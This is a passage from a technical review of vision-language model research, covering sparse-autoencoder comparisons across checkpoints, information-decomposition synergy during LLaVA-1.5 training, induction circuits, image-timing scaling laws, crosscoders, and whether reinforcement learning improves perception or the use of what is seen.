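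The earlier checkpoint may also have had less accuracy to lose. Guessing on true-or-false questions gives about 50%, so a model that starts at 80% can lose 30 points before it does no better than guessing, but one that starts at 55% can lose only 5. The study doesn't give pt-448's accuracy before the removals. Low initial accuracy could also explain the sign reversals, since we would expect small changes in either direction from a model that is mostly guessing. It can't explain every row, because accuracy on "ahead of" fell by 10 points in both checkpoints. That exact match is less striking than it looks, because a 10-point drop could be as few as 4 questions out of 39.

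Batra and colleagues do not control for these problems in the earlier checkpoint, where they neither select features nor run their random-feature control. A better test would train an SAE on each checkpoint, choose ten features from each, and remove all twenty in both models. If instruction tuning strengthened spatial features, the ones chosen in pt-448 should also matter more in mix-448. If each set mattered most in the model it came from, the threefold increase would mainly result from how the features were selected. The test should also report accuracy before each removal and use different questions from those used to choose the features.

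However well it is run, this experiment can't show that the features were absent from Gemma 2 2B, the language model inside pt-448, because that checkpoint is already a VLM. Another experiment suggests that some of the relevant mechanisms existed before instruction tuning. When Batra and colleagues added all ten feature directions to the base version of PaliGemma 2, its VSR accuracy rose by 3.7 points. The gain is small, but we would not expect one if the base model couldn't use these directions.

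The evidence is at least as consistent with visual training strengthening and redirecting the model's existing spatial features as with training creating them from scratch.

### What pairs of checkpoints leave out

The restriction to text tokens is the hardest limit to remove. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* offers a possible way around it by training the connector to produce visual tokens that a text SAE can reconstruct. This more than tripled how often the strongest features matched something in the picture. But the method creates a new VLM with a different connector, so researchers can't use it to learn what training did to an existing model such as LLaVA-MORE.

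The two Oxford studies are also limited to language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested safety and text-reading features only in PaliGemma 2. Continuing to train existing SAEs takes fairly little compute, but it is possible only if someone has published SAEs for the original language model. Palacios and colleagues did test a larger model, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, and the middle layers again mattered most on questions that depend on the image. They switched layers on and off in the finished model, without retraining it.

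Two checkpoints also can't show when a feature changed. If the "above" feature has a cosine of 0.6 at the end of training, it may have rotated in the first few hundred steps, when the model first received images, or slowly throughout. It may also have rotated further and then partly back. In PaliGemma 2, the comparison with Gemma 2 covers both multimodal pretraining and instruction tuning, so a feature could have rotated during either stage. Researchers would need SAEs from many intermediate checkpoints to tell these possibilities apart.

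## When in training vision and language begin to be combined

A series of checkpoints from one training run can show whether a model learns to combine vision and language suddenly or gradually. It could also help answer the harder question of whether visual training builds new circuits for combining images with text or connects images to circuits the language model already had.

### Eight checkpoints of LLaVA-1.5

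Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, repeated the published training of LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they saved four equally spaced checkpoints during connector alignment and four during visual instruction tuning. At each checkpoint, they used partial information decomposition (PID) to estimate synergy, the information about the model's answer that only the image and the question together provide.

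The multiple-choice test questions came from MMBench (general visual reasoning) and PMC-VQA (medical images). The model answered each question with both inputs, with noise replacing the image, and with noise replacing the text. Synergy stayed negligible throughout alignment and rose during instruction tuning, so the researchers identify instruction tuning as the stage where the model learns to combine images and text.

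Synergy then became the largest component in the 7-billion-parameter model, while language-unique information became the largest in the 13-billion-parameter model. Both models were trained with the same data and recipe, but only one run was reported at each size, so the difference could also be chance variation between runs.

There is some evidence that synergy reflects how much a model uses the image. When Xiu and colleagues removed the image in tests of 26 fully trained models, those with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.81 on MMBench and 0.40 on PMC-VQA.

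Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found little synergy in LLaVA-1.5-7B and mostly language-unique information at its final layer, but the two studies define the language source differently. Wu and colleagues used the model's hidden states at the question positions, which may already contain information from the image. Xiu and colleagues used the text embeddings that enter the language model, before they mix with image information. The same information can therefore count as language-unique in one study and synergistic in the other.

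The flat line during alignment has a less interesting possible explanation. The method adds up the model's scores for the answer options, and if the total is below 0.3, it replaces the model's preferences with equal probabilities. This keeps weak guesses from looking confident, but it also hides the preferences of a model that hasn't yet learned to answer with a letter. Here is an invented example:

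| | A | B | C | D | Total | What the method records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During alignment | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 25% each |
| After instruction tuning | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% |

The model prefers A by the same ratio in both rows, but the method detects this only in the second. If most answers fall below the threshold, every PID component is near zero.

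That pattern appeared during alignment, when language-unique information was also near zero even though the frozen language model could already answer questions in text. Changing the threshold to 0.2 or 0.4 made almost no difference, but Xiu and colleagues report this check only for four finished models. Scoring the alignment checkpoints without a threshold would be a better test. It is worth trying because *LatentLens* found that visual tokens already matched text representations in models where only the connector had been trained.

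Even if the rise is real, the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it was sudden. Only four come from the stage where synergy rises, so a jump in the first hundred steps and a steady climb over the first quarter of the stage would look the same. Synergy in the smaller model kept growing at later checkpoints, which suggests at least part of the change was gradual. Instruction tuning both unfreezes the language model and replaces captions with conversations, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

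### A circuit for copying labels

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, studied one ability in models small enough to follow closely. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Suppose a prompt contains a bus labelled "A", a taxi labelled "B", and then another bus. An induction circuit can find the new bus's label in two steps:

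1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each label copies information from the item just before it. The position of "A" now also carries the information "comes after a bus".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the new bus attends to the position that carries this information and copies its label, "A".

Huang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a synthetic version of this task, with random vectors in place of words and pictures. Each class $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, and an example of the class is

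$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets how much examples of one class differ. The models first learned the task with a single kind of item, which stands in for text and had 8,192 classes. The researchers then added a second kind through a small connector and trained on triples, each made up of an item of the first kind, an item of the second kind and their shared label.

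To follow the circuit as it formed, they computed progress measures from the attention weights. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ places on position $j$, the two main ones are

$$\mathrm{PH} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_i a_{i,i-1}, \qquad \mathrm{Ind} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P} a_{q,j}$$

Here $L$ is the sequence length, $q$ is the position of the item to be labelled, and $P$ is the set of labels that belong to examples of the same class. PH is high when positions attend to the one just before them, and Ind is high when the new item attends to the correct labels. Context-label accuracy measures how often the model predicts any label that appears in the prompt, so a model that labels the second bus "B" scores well even though its answer is wrong.

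| Correlation with in-context accuracy | First kind of item only | After adding the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token strength (layer 1) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Induction strength (layer 2) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Context-label accuracy | 0.65 | 0.02 |

By the second stage, the models almost always predicted a label from the prompt, so this measure varied too little to show a correlation. The 0.02 therefore doesn't mean that using the prompt stopped mattering. Huang and colleagues conclude that the first stage installs the circuit and the second mainly refines the matching step so that it also works for the new kind of item. Once the circuit was in place, the new kind needed only 256 classes.

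Interventions confirmed that the finished models depend on these heads. Accuracy fell from 97% to 20% without the previous-token head, and to 6%, chance level for the 16 possible labels, without the induction head.

However, the layout of the sequences makes reuse easier than it might be in a real VLM. In each triple, the second item comes directly before the label, where the first kind of item was during the first stage. A head that has learned to copy from one position back can therefore pick up the new item without adjustment. Reversing the two items would show whether the circuit can adapt to a new arrangement.

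Huang and colleagues also looked for the circuit in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ranking its attention heads by the same measures and comparing them with those of the text-only Qwen2.5-3B. For each type, seven of the VLM's top ten heads were in the text model's top twenty, far more than expected by chance. On 50 image-labelling questions, where guessing would give 50%, removing the five strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from 74% to 58%, a difference of eight answers.

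They then fine-tuned the VLM on this task and measured it every 25 steps. Previous-token strength stayed flat while induction strength rose with accuracy, as in the small models. These measurements are much more closely spaced than those for LLaVA, but they cover a finished VLM learning one more task, so they can't show what happened when Qwen first received images.

The result also covers only one operation, copying a label from earlier in the prompt. Text models do this all the time, so it is a natural candidate for reuse, but finding the colour of a bus in a set of visual tokens may not be.

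### When images arrive late

The order of training could matter too, because a language model that has trained on text for longer has more existing circuits to rely on. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong et al., 2026) varied the length of the text-only phase in models with 2.3 billion parameters. These models, which also generate images, process text and image tokens in shared attention layers but separate MLPs.

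In one experiment, every model trained on a trillion tokens. The first 0 to 800 billion, depending on the model, were text only, and the rest were half text and half image data. Longer text-only phases led to steadily worse image generation and worse scores on most groups of visual questions. But they also reduced the amount of image data, from 500 billion tokens with no text-only phase to 100 billion with the longest, which could explain the decline by itself.

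A second experiment removed this problem. The researchers took text-only checkpoints from 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800 billion tokens and trained each on the same further 200 billion, half of them image data. The MLPs for image tokens started from random weights in every run. The researchers measured how active the visual part of each model was in four ways:

- the size of the image MLPs' outputs during training
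- the size of those outputs when the trained model processes or generates an image
- the size of the embeddings for the markers that open and close an image
- the share of attention on image tokens

All four fell as the text-only phase grew longer. Han and colleagues call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a well-trained language model solves visual problems through shortcuts in language.

The pattern is consistent, but the explanation needs more evidence. The five models had equal amounts of image data but very different amounts of text, from 100 to 900 billion tokens. A model with little language training may attend to the image more because it has little other information to use. The effect of an MLP's output depends on its size relative to the residual stream, so a smaller output is not necessarily less useful. Falling attention to the image is as ambiguous here as it was for long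 answers. All the runs used the same random seed. Removing the image from each model's input and comparing the drops in accuracy would test more directly how much each model uses the image.

Han and colleagues also trained models on text, image understanding and image generation one after another, in all six possible orders. All of these models did worse on visual tasks than one trained on all three together, even when 12.5% of the data in later stages came from earlier ones. Forgetting probably explains some of the gap, so this result is weaker evidence about how the model learns to combine image and text.

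### How loss depends on when images enter

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, kept the amounts of text and captioned images fixed and changed only the schedule. They trained models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, all with a pretrained image encoder, and fitted a formula for the loss on held-out data:

$$L = L_0 + A\,D^{-\alpha} + \sigma B_0\,\rho(R)\,\Phi$$

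The second term describes ordinary learning, where loss falls as the effective amount of data $D$ grows. For the loss on captions,

$$D = \text{caption tokens} + w \times \text{text tokens}$$

and the fitted $w$ is 0.013. It therefore takes about 77 text tokens to reduce caption loss as much as one caption token does. In the other direction, a caption token is worth 0.44 text tokens for the loss on text. The result is quite different for web pages that mix pictures with running text, where a text token is worth 1.34 of the page's own tokens.

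The last term describes how the model adapts to a new mixture of data. $R$ is the share of captions once images enter, and $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1 as training on the mixture continues. The sign $\sigma$ is negative for caption loss and positive for text loss, so a mixture with more captions helps one and hurts the other. The size of the effect depends on

$$\rho(R) = \frac{kR}{kR + 1 - R}$$

With fixed amounts of data, $D$ is the same no matter when images enter, so timing matters only through the last term. Starting images later packs the same captions into a shorter final phase. If $R$ rises from 45% to 78%, the fitted $\rho$ rises from 61% to 87% of its maximum for caption loss ($k = 1.95$) and from 8% to 27% for text loss ($k = 0.105$).

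The measured losses moved in the predicted directions:

| Model size | When images enter | Share of captions from then on | Caption loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | From the start | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 |
| 300 million | Late | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 |
| 1 billion | From the start | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 1 billion | Late | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 |

An even later schedule left no text for the final phase, and text loss nearly doubled. The advantage of late entry for captions also shrinks in larger models. The fitted effect is proportional to $N^{-0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so it halves when $N$ quadruples. The harm to text loss hardly depends on model size.

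Liew and colleagues tested the models without instruction tuning on questions about images, by turning each answer option into a statement and checking which one the model gave the highest probability. Scores had no consistent relationship with caption loss, so part of the benefit of late entry may be that the model has recently been trained to write captions.

Both studies recommend introducing images early, but for different reasons, and their results for later entry mostly point in opposite directions.

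| As images enter later | Han and colleagues, trillion-token experiment | Liew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of image data | Falls from 500 to 100 billion tokens | Stays the same |
| Amount of text | Rises from 500 to 900 billion tokens | Stays the same |
| Language results | Slightly better | Worse |
| Vision results | Mostly worse on benchmarks | Lower caption loss, no consistent change on benchmarks |

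The different budgets could explain much of this. In the first study, introducing images later means training on more text and fewer images, so we would expect better language and worse vision even if timing had no effect. The second study isolates timing better, but its models are small and its main measure of vision is caption loss. The evidence that introducing images early helps preserve language ability is fairly good, but whether it helps vision is still open.

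Neither study shows when individual circuits form. Liew and colleagues found that once images enter training, loss falls smoothly after an initial transient. However, a smooth average loss can hide abrupt changes in particular skills.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints by learning a single dictionary for all of them at once. It reads the activations $x_c$ that the same input produces at each checkpoint $c$, and computes one shared list of features:

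$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}f + b^c$$

Feature 500 is then the same feature everywhere, but each checkpoint has its own decoder direction for it. If the direction has a length near zero at one checkpoint, the feature is absent there. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert W^{2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}{\lVert W^{1}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert + \lVert W^{2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}$$

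A feature can be present without affecting the answer, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, added a measure of importance. They estimated the effect of removing each feature on the model's preference for the correct answer, which they call the indirect effect (IE), and compared it across checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^{2}_i|}{|\mathrm{IE}^{1}_i| + |\mathrm{IE}^{2}_i|}$$

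Together, the two measures could help distinguish reuse from new construction in a VLM. Here are two invented features, measured before and after visual training on questions about images:

| Feature | Decoder length before and after | RelDec | Effect before and after | RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02, 0.18 | 0.9 |
| New | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02, 0.18 | 0.9 |

Both features become important for visual questions, but only the second was nearly absent before. RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps equally at both checkpoints scores 0.5, and so does one that helps at one checkpoint and hurts by the same amount at the other. Researchers would also need to look at the original effects to tell these cases apart.

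Bayazit and colleagues applied the method to three text-only models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, to study how they learn subject-verb agreement. In Pythia, accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The important early features often detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans" in "vans". Features for broader categories, such as plural nouns for people, became important by 4 billion tokens. More such features, including one for prepositions, gained importance by 286 billion tokens, long after accuracy had levelled off.

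So the behaviour changed fairly quickly, while the features behind it kept changing for much longer. If VLMs learn to combine vision and language in a similar way, their accuracy may change suddenly while their features change gradually.

BLOOM, a multilingual model, is a closer parallel to vision and language. Early in training, its features were often specific to one language. By the end, its most important features for verb agreement overlapped more across languages, especially those with a Latin script, though the overlap stayed lower for Hindi and Arabic. A crosscoder could show whether a VLM's separate features for pictures of buses and the word "bus" merge in the same way, though pictures and words differ much more than French and English do.

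*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed components instead of features, tracing how OLMo-7B recalled facts at 40 checkpoints and in the finished model. The share of attention heads involved grew from 11% to 41%. Heads that contributed to many kinds of words appeared first and changed little, while more specialised heads appeared later and often changed roles.

For heads specific to one fact, the overlap between the finished model and the previous checkpoint was only 0.2. The two are 1.9 trillion tokens apart, though, so the low overlap doesn't show rapid turnover late in training. Hakimi and colleagues also report that MLPs were more stable than heads, but they used a different threshold for each and compared whole MLP layers with individual heads, so the difference is hard to interpret.

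### What a crosscoder for a VLM would need

To find when a model begins to combine vision and language, researchers first need checkpoints saved during training. OLMo-7B's developers saved one every 500 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in the first quarter of training and every 1,000 steps after that, about 800 in total. Even at this spacing, only one or two checkpoints would fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when induction heads formed in the language model that Barez and colleagues discuss.

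Researchers can use public VLM checkpoints from the ends of training stages, such as the two versions of PaliGemma 2 that Batra and colleagues compared. To study training more closely, Xiu and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Liew and colleagues each trained their own models. LLaVA-1.5 is a practical choice for such work because its training recipe is public, and Xiu and colleagues repeated it on servers with eight A100 chips. Saving checkpoints after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps of instruction tuning would mainly require storage, about 14 gigabytes for each copy of the 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision.

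The checkpoints must also be able to process the same inputs. A text-only model has no connector, so it can't take a photograph, and giving it a caption instead would mix the effect of training with the effect of changing the input. In LLaVA-1.5, the checkpoint from the end of alignment can serve as the baseline instead, because it has a working connector and its language model is still unchanged. The alignment checkpoints can also be used to check a crosscoder, because they should all produce identical activations on text-only input. Any difference the crosscoder shows between them on that input is an artefact.

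Choosing training data for the crosscoder is harder for vision-language models than for text models. Bayazit and colleagues used 400 million tokens for each crosscoder. Examples in Naghashyar and colleagues' study of LLaVA-MORE have roughly 630 tokens each, so reaching 400 million would take about 630,000 image-question pairs. About nine tenths of the tokens would be visual, so the sample would need rebalancing, as it does for SAEs.

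RelIE also needs questions whose correct and wrong answers differ by a single word. Pairs of photographs that differ only in the colour of a bus would work, but sentences about buses would not, because the model could answer without the image.

The amount of computation looks manageable for one layer. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 to compare three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model at its middle layer. With eight checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, producing the activations alone would take roughly 19 times as much computation for the same number of tokens. Covering every layer would take far more, and they expect difficulties beyond 7 billion parameters.

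A crosscoder could overstate how much is new, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found mixed meanings in features assigned to only one model.

### Reuse or new construction

There is decent evidence that models joining a trained language model to an image encoder reuse what the language model already had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B seems to have inherited most of its label-copying heads, and the models in *LatentLens* in which only the connector was trained reused a frozen language model's existing space. Batra and colleagues' results for PaliGemma 2 also fit, since adding spatial features from the tuned model slightly improved the version without instruction tuning.

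The evidence is weaker for the parts of the model that process the image. *Same Task, Different Circuits* found almost no overlap beyond chance between the components that process pictures and those that process the equivalent text. A text token also did very little to lower caption loss in Liew and colleagues' models, which suggests that text training gave them little that helped them describe pictures.

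Han and colleagues found, however, that adding up to 200 billion text tokens to a fixed amount of image data improved results on every group of visual questions. These findings are compatible if questions about images depend more on language skills than short web captions do. A model that combines vision and language late in training may well learn new ways to read images and reuse old ways to process what it reads.

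Models trained on images and text from the start have no finished text circuits to reuse. When Huang and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained on both kinds of item together, the diversity of the second kind mattered more, which they attribute to that kind's position next to the label. The first kind therefore dominated in their main experiments because of the order of training, so findings about reuse in Qwen may not apply to models trained on images from the beginning.

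Early training on images doesn't guarantee that a model will process vision and language together. Han and colleagues found that language and image training helped each other most when the two modalities shared attention and normalisation but had separate MLPs. Sharing the MLPs as well made performance on each modality worse than training on it alone. Language improved even when the images were plain backgrounds, so the improvement can't depend on the model learning about objects from them. Gemma 3's pretraining also included images, yet Yang and colleagues found mostly separate visual and semantic features until about layer 20.

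Researchers could test reuse directly by intervening before visual training, for example by freezing the language model and training only the connector and encoder. Huang and colleagues came close to this with pictures of handwritten characters. Better image encoders improved accuracy even with the rest of the model frozen, but the gains levelled off unless the researchers trained the rest too. Existing circuits were enough for the initial gains, and refining them brought more.

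The other version would permanently disable the label-copying heads in a language model and then train it on images. If the model never learned to label images from examples, the old circuit would be necessary. If it formed a new circuit in other heads, models would reuse the old one only because it already existed when images were added, and a model trained on text and images from the start might learn a different solution.

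## Whether reinforcement learning improves seeing or the use of what is seen

If a VLM answers more questions about pictures correctly after reinforcement learning, its image encoder may be supplying better information, or its language model may be making better use of the same information. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, from October 2026, argues for the second explanation.

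### Four environments and three probes

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 150 steps in each of four environments. The model had to cross a grid without falling into holes (FrozenLake), combine two cards to make 12 (EzPoints), push boxes onto targets (Sokoban) or find an object in simulated rooms (Navigation). Its success rate rose from 16% to 78% in FrozenLake, from 2% to 81% in EzPoints and from 13% to 80% in Sokoban.

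Better planning could explain all of this, so the researchers also asked simple questions about single images, such as how many holes a grid has or which object is straight ahead. After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert games per environment did not improve accuracy on these questions. But it used a learning rate ten times higher and taught the model to write reasoning from templates, which may have made the model worse at answering other kinds of questions.

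To locate the improvement, the researchers trained probes on 11 checkpoints, starting with the original model. Each probe was a small neural network that predicted the answer to the image question from the encoder's output, the language model's middle layer (layer 17) or its last layer (layer 35).

| Probe location | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 65.6–68.9% throughout | 20.7–23.6% throughout |
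| Layer 17 | 80.6%, rising to 93.3% at its peak | 47.9%, rising to 63.6% |
| Layer 35 | 80.6%, rising to 85.6% | 46.4%, rising to 60.7% |

Navigation showed a similar pattern. In EzPoints, the encoder probe was already 98–100% accurate, leaving almost no room to improve. The researchers repeated the FrozenLake experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B. The encoder probe's accuracy stayed between 70.6% and 74.4%, while accuracy at layer 17 rose from 78.9% to 85.0%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the language model uses visual information.

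### What the flat encoder results show

The encoder probe can't support that conclusion by itself, because it misses much of what the encoder provides. Before any reinforcement learning, the FrozenLake probe was 80.6% accurate at layer 17 but under 70% at the encoder. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so whatever layer 17 contains about the holes must already be in the encoder's output in some form. The encoder could therefore have improved in a way that the language model could use but the encoder probe missed.

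The test sets are also small. FrozenLake's has 180 images, so the range from 65.6% to 68.9% is a difference of only six images, and a real improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The rise at layer 17 is much harder to attribute to chance, since it amounts to 23 images at its peak and 20 at the end.

A more basic problem is that the study reports that supervised fine-tuning updated every parameter, but doesn't report whether reinforcement learning with GRPO updated the encoder's weights. If the encoder was frozen, its output could not have changed, and the small fluctuations would come only from training a new probe each time. The flat line would then be a result of the setup and would not show how reinforcement learning affects an encoder. Comparing the encoder's weights in the first and last checkpoints would take minutes and would show whether they changed.

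Even if the weights did change, stable probe accuracy doesn't mean the representations stayed the same, as the researchers acknowledge. An encoder could represent the holes in new directions, or learn to represent something the probes didn't test, without changing their accuracy.

There is better evidence that the original model used its visual information poorly. It answered 28.9% of the hole-counting questions correctly, while the probe on its last layer reached 80.6%. The probe had the advantage of training on 720 labelled grids, but the gap is large. Even a gain of 11 points would raise the model's own accuracy to about 40%, so most of the gap would remain after reinforcement learning.

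### Adding attention to the image

The researchers then examined whether changes in attention could explain why the model made better use of what it saw. During training, RAPT, the average attention per token relative to all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358 for the image and fell from 2.698 to 2.660 for the text. An image token's attention relative to a text token's therefore rose by about 7%.

To test whether such a shift could improve the answers, they added a fixed bias to the original model's attention:

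$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \lambda M\right)V$$

$M$ is 1 for visual tokens and 0 for all others, so the bias multiplies the weight of every visual token by $e^\lambda$ before normalisation. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a head that gave the image 10% of its attention would give it about 15%. The bias requires no training. It can't direct the model to the holes, because it boosts every visual token equally.

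The researchers chose $\lambda$ from nine values between 0 and 5 by five-fold cross-validation, which means testing each value on images held out from the rest. They normally applied the bias in the second half of the language model's layers, which they call deep:

| Tokens and layers that get the bias | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
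| Image, deep layers | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| Image, shallow layers | 31.7% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 79.0% |
| Image, all layers | 33.9% | 82.2% | 26.4% | 80.6% |
| Text, deep layers | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |
| Whole prompt, deep layers | 30.6% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 78.9% |

Applying the image bias in the deep layers raised accuracy by 5.0 points in FrozenLake, 1.1 in EzPoints, 2.9 in Sokoban and 1.8 in Navigation. Reinforcement learning added no more than about 11 points in any environment, so the bias recovered at least 45% of that gain in FrozenLake and at least 10–26% in the others. The exact shares are unclear because the study plots the reinforcement learning gains but doesn't list them all.

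The last row, where the bias covers the whole prompt, suggests how seriously to take the small differences. This bias multiplies every weight by the same amount, so it cancels out when the model produces the first token of its answer. FrozenLake's answers are single digits and the question asks for only the number, so if the model complied, accuracy should have stayed at exactly 28.9%, but it rose by 1.7 points. Either the model wrote other words first, or the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the balance between image and text. EzPoints' 1.1-point gain is only two images out of 180, so it means very little. The 5-point gain in FrozenLake is more convincing, especially as biasing the text instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

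Cross-validation reduces the chance that the chosen bias helped only by luck, but it doesn't make the bias resemble the change made by reinforcement learning. The smallest non-zero bias tested, 0.25, raises a visual token's weight relative to a text token's by 28%, about four times the average shift during training. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly large increase in attention to the image can help, but this is weak evidence that a much smaller increase caused the gains from reinforcement learning. A few heads may have shifted much more than the average, but the experiment doesn't test this because it applies the same bias to every head in a layer.

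The researchers also added the bias to checkpoints already trained with reinforcement learning. In FrozenLake, this raised accuracy by another 3.9–7.8 points, about as much as it had for the original model. If reinforcement learning had worked mainly by making the same shift, the bias would probably have added less. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore probably came from other changes in the language model, or from the encoder if its weights were trained.

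A second version of the bias, trained on labelled image questions with the rest of the model frozen, raised Qwen3-VL-4B's FrozenLake accuracy from 42.2% to 53.3%. Reinforcement learning took the same model to 51.9%. Training on the correct answers gave the bias an advantage, but its success still confirms that the model had information it wasn't using. Reinforcement learning may have improved accuracy in a different way.

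### Encoders that improve more than under supervised training

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They joined SigLIP 2 encoders to Qwen2.5 language models, trained the combined models on about 3 million examples, and then continued with either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred ($y^c$) and one rejected ($y^r$):

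$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't sample new answers during training, and some researchers would not call it reinforcement learning.

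Both methods used the same 20,000 images and questions and updated all parameters, including the encoder's. The DPO models did better on tasks that depend on visual detail. With one encoder, they led by 4.2 points on text and charts and by 2.4 on other vision-centred questions, but their lead on questions that rely on knowledge was generally marginal.

Song and colleagues then tested the vision encoders without the language model. A simple classifier on their output recognised ImageNet objects more accurately after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, by 1.8 to 2.0 points in the cases they highlight. The DPO-trained encoders were also better at labelling which patches belong to which object, by 1.1 points for one CLIP encoder. In example images, the training signal reaching the encoder was concentrated on the parts relevant to the question under DPO and more scattered under supervised fine-tuning.

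They also froze each encoder, attached a fresh Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained that language model and its connector on the same data. The new model averaged 52.4% over 16 benchmarks with the original SigLIP 2 encoder, 54.6% with the encoder from the supervised model, and 55.6% with the one from the DPO model. This is stronger evidence than the classifiers provide, because it shows that another language model can use the difference between the encoders.

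The comparison still gives DPO some advantages over supervised fine-tuning. Only DPO uses the rejected answers, and the data came from a collection made for preference training. When Song and colleagues limited the preferred answers to fewer than 30 words, which suits supervised fine-tuning better, DPO's average lead fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model and from 1.7 to 0.5 with the 3-billion-parameter one.

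### Why the results need not conflict

DPO and GRPO differ enough that they could affect the encoder differently. But the choice of algorithm can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model in the October study.

| | October 2026 study | Song and colleagues, DPO | Song and colleagues, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5 with SigLIP 2 and other encoders | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
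| Training | 150 steps in each environment | 20,000 preference pairs | 1,500 steps |
| Encoder updated | Not stated | Yes | Yes, in the code they used |
| Tests of the encoder | Counting and recognising objects in the environments | ImageNet and segmentation | ImageNet and segmentation |
| Compared with | The same model before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Result | No consistent change | Higher scores | 1.9 points higher on ImageNet, 1.8 on segmentation |

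The last two rows matter most. Suppose an encoder scores 54% on ImageNet before post-training, 54% after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised fine-tuning. The first study would correctly report no improvement over the original encoder, and the second would correctly report that reinforcement learning produced a better encoder than supervised fine-tuning did. Song and colleagues don't give the score just before post-training, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning improved the encoder or supervised fine-tuning damaged it.

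The transfer experiment doesn't settle this either. The encoder from the DPO model beats the original SigLIP 2 by 3.2 points, but it was also trained on the 3 million earlier examples. The supervised encoder was trained on those examples too, and it beats the original by 2.2 points. The 1-point difference between the two methods could be a gain from DPO, a loss from supervised fine-tuning, or some of both.

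The results would conflict if the October study had updated its encoder and the encoder's general recognition had stayed flat, while an otherwise similar run by Song and colleagues improved on its starting point. Neither study reports enough to check this. A first step that takes little compute would be to probe the October study's supervised checkpoints the same way as its GRPO checkpoints. If the encoder's accuracy fell during supervised fine-tuning, both findings could easily be right.

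### Evidence from reasoning benchmarks

Other 2026 studies mostly find that reinforcement learning helps reasoning more than perception, but they usually measure perception through the whole model's answers. A model can fail such a test even when its encoder works well.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* compares models before and after reinforcement learning in three public training recipes. Its vision score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black one. This score fell in two recipes (from 47% to 42% and from 40% to 35%) and rose in the third (from 44% to 50%). A second score measures how often the model solves a mathematics problem both from the picture and from a written description of it. That score rose in all three recipes, by 3 to 8 points. The researchers call it vision-to-reasoning alignment, but better mathematics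 alone could raise it.

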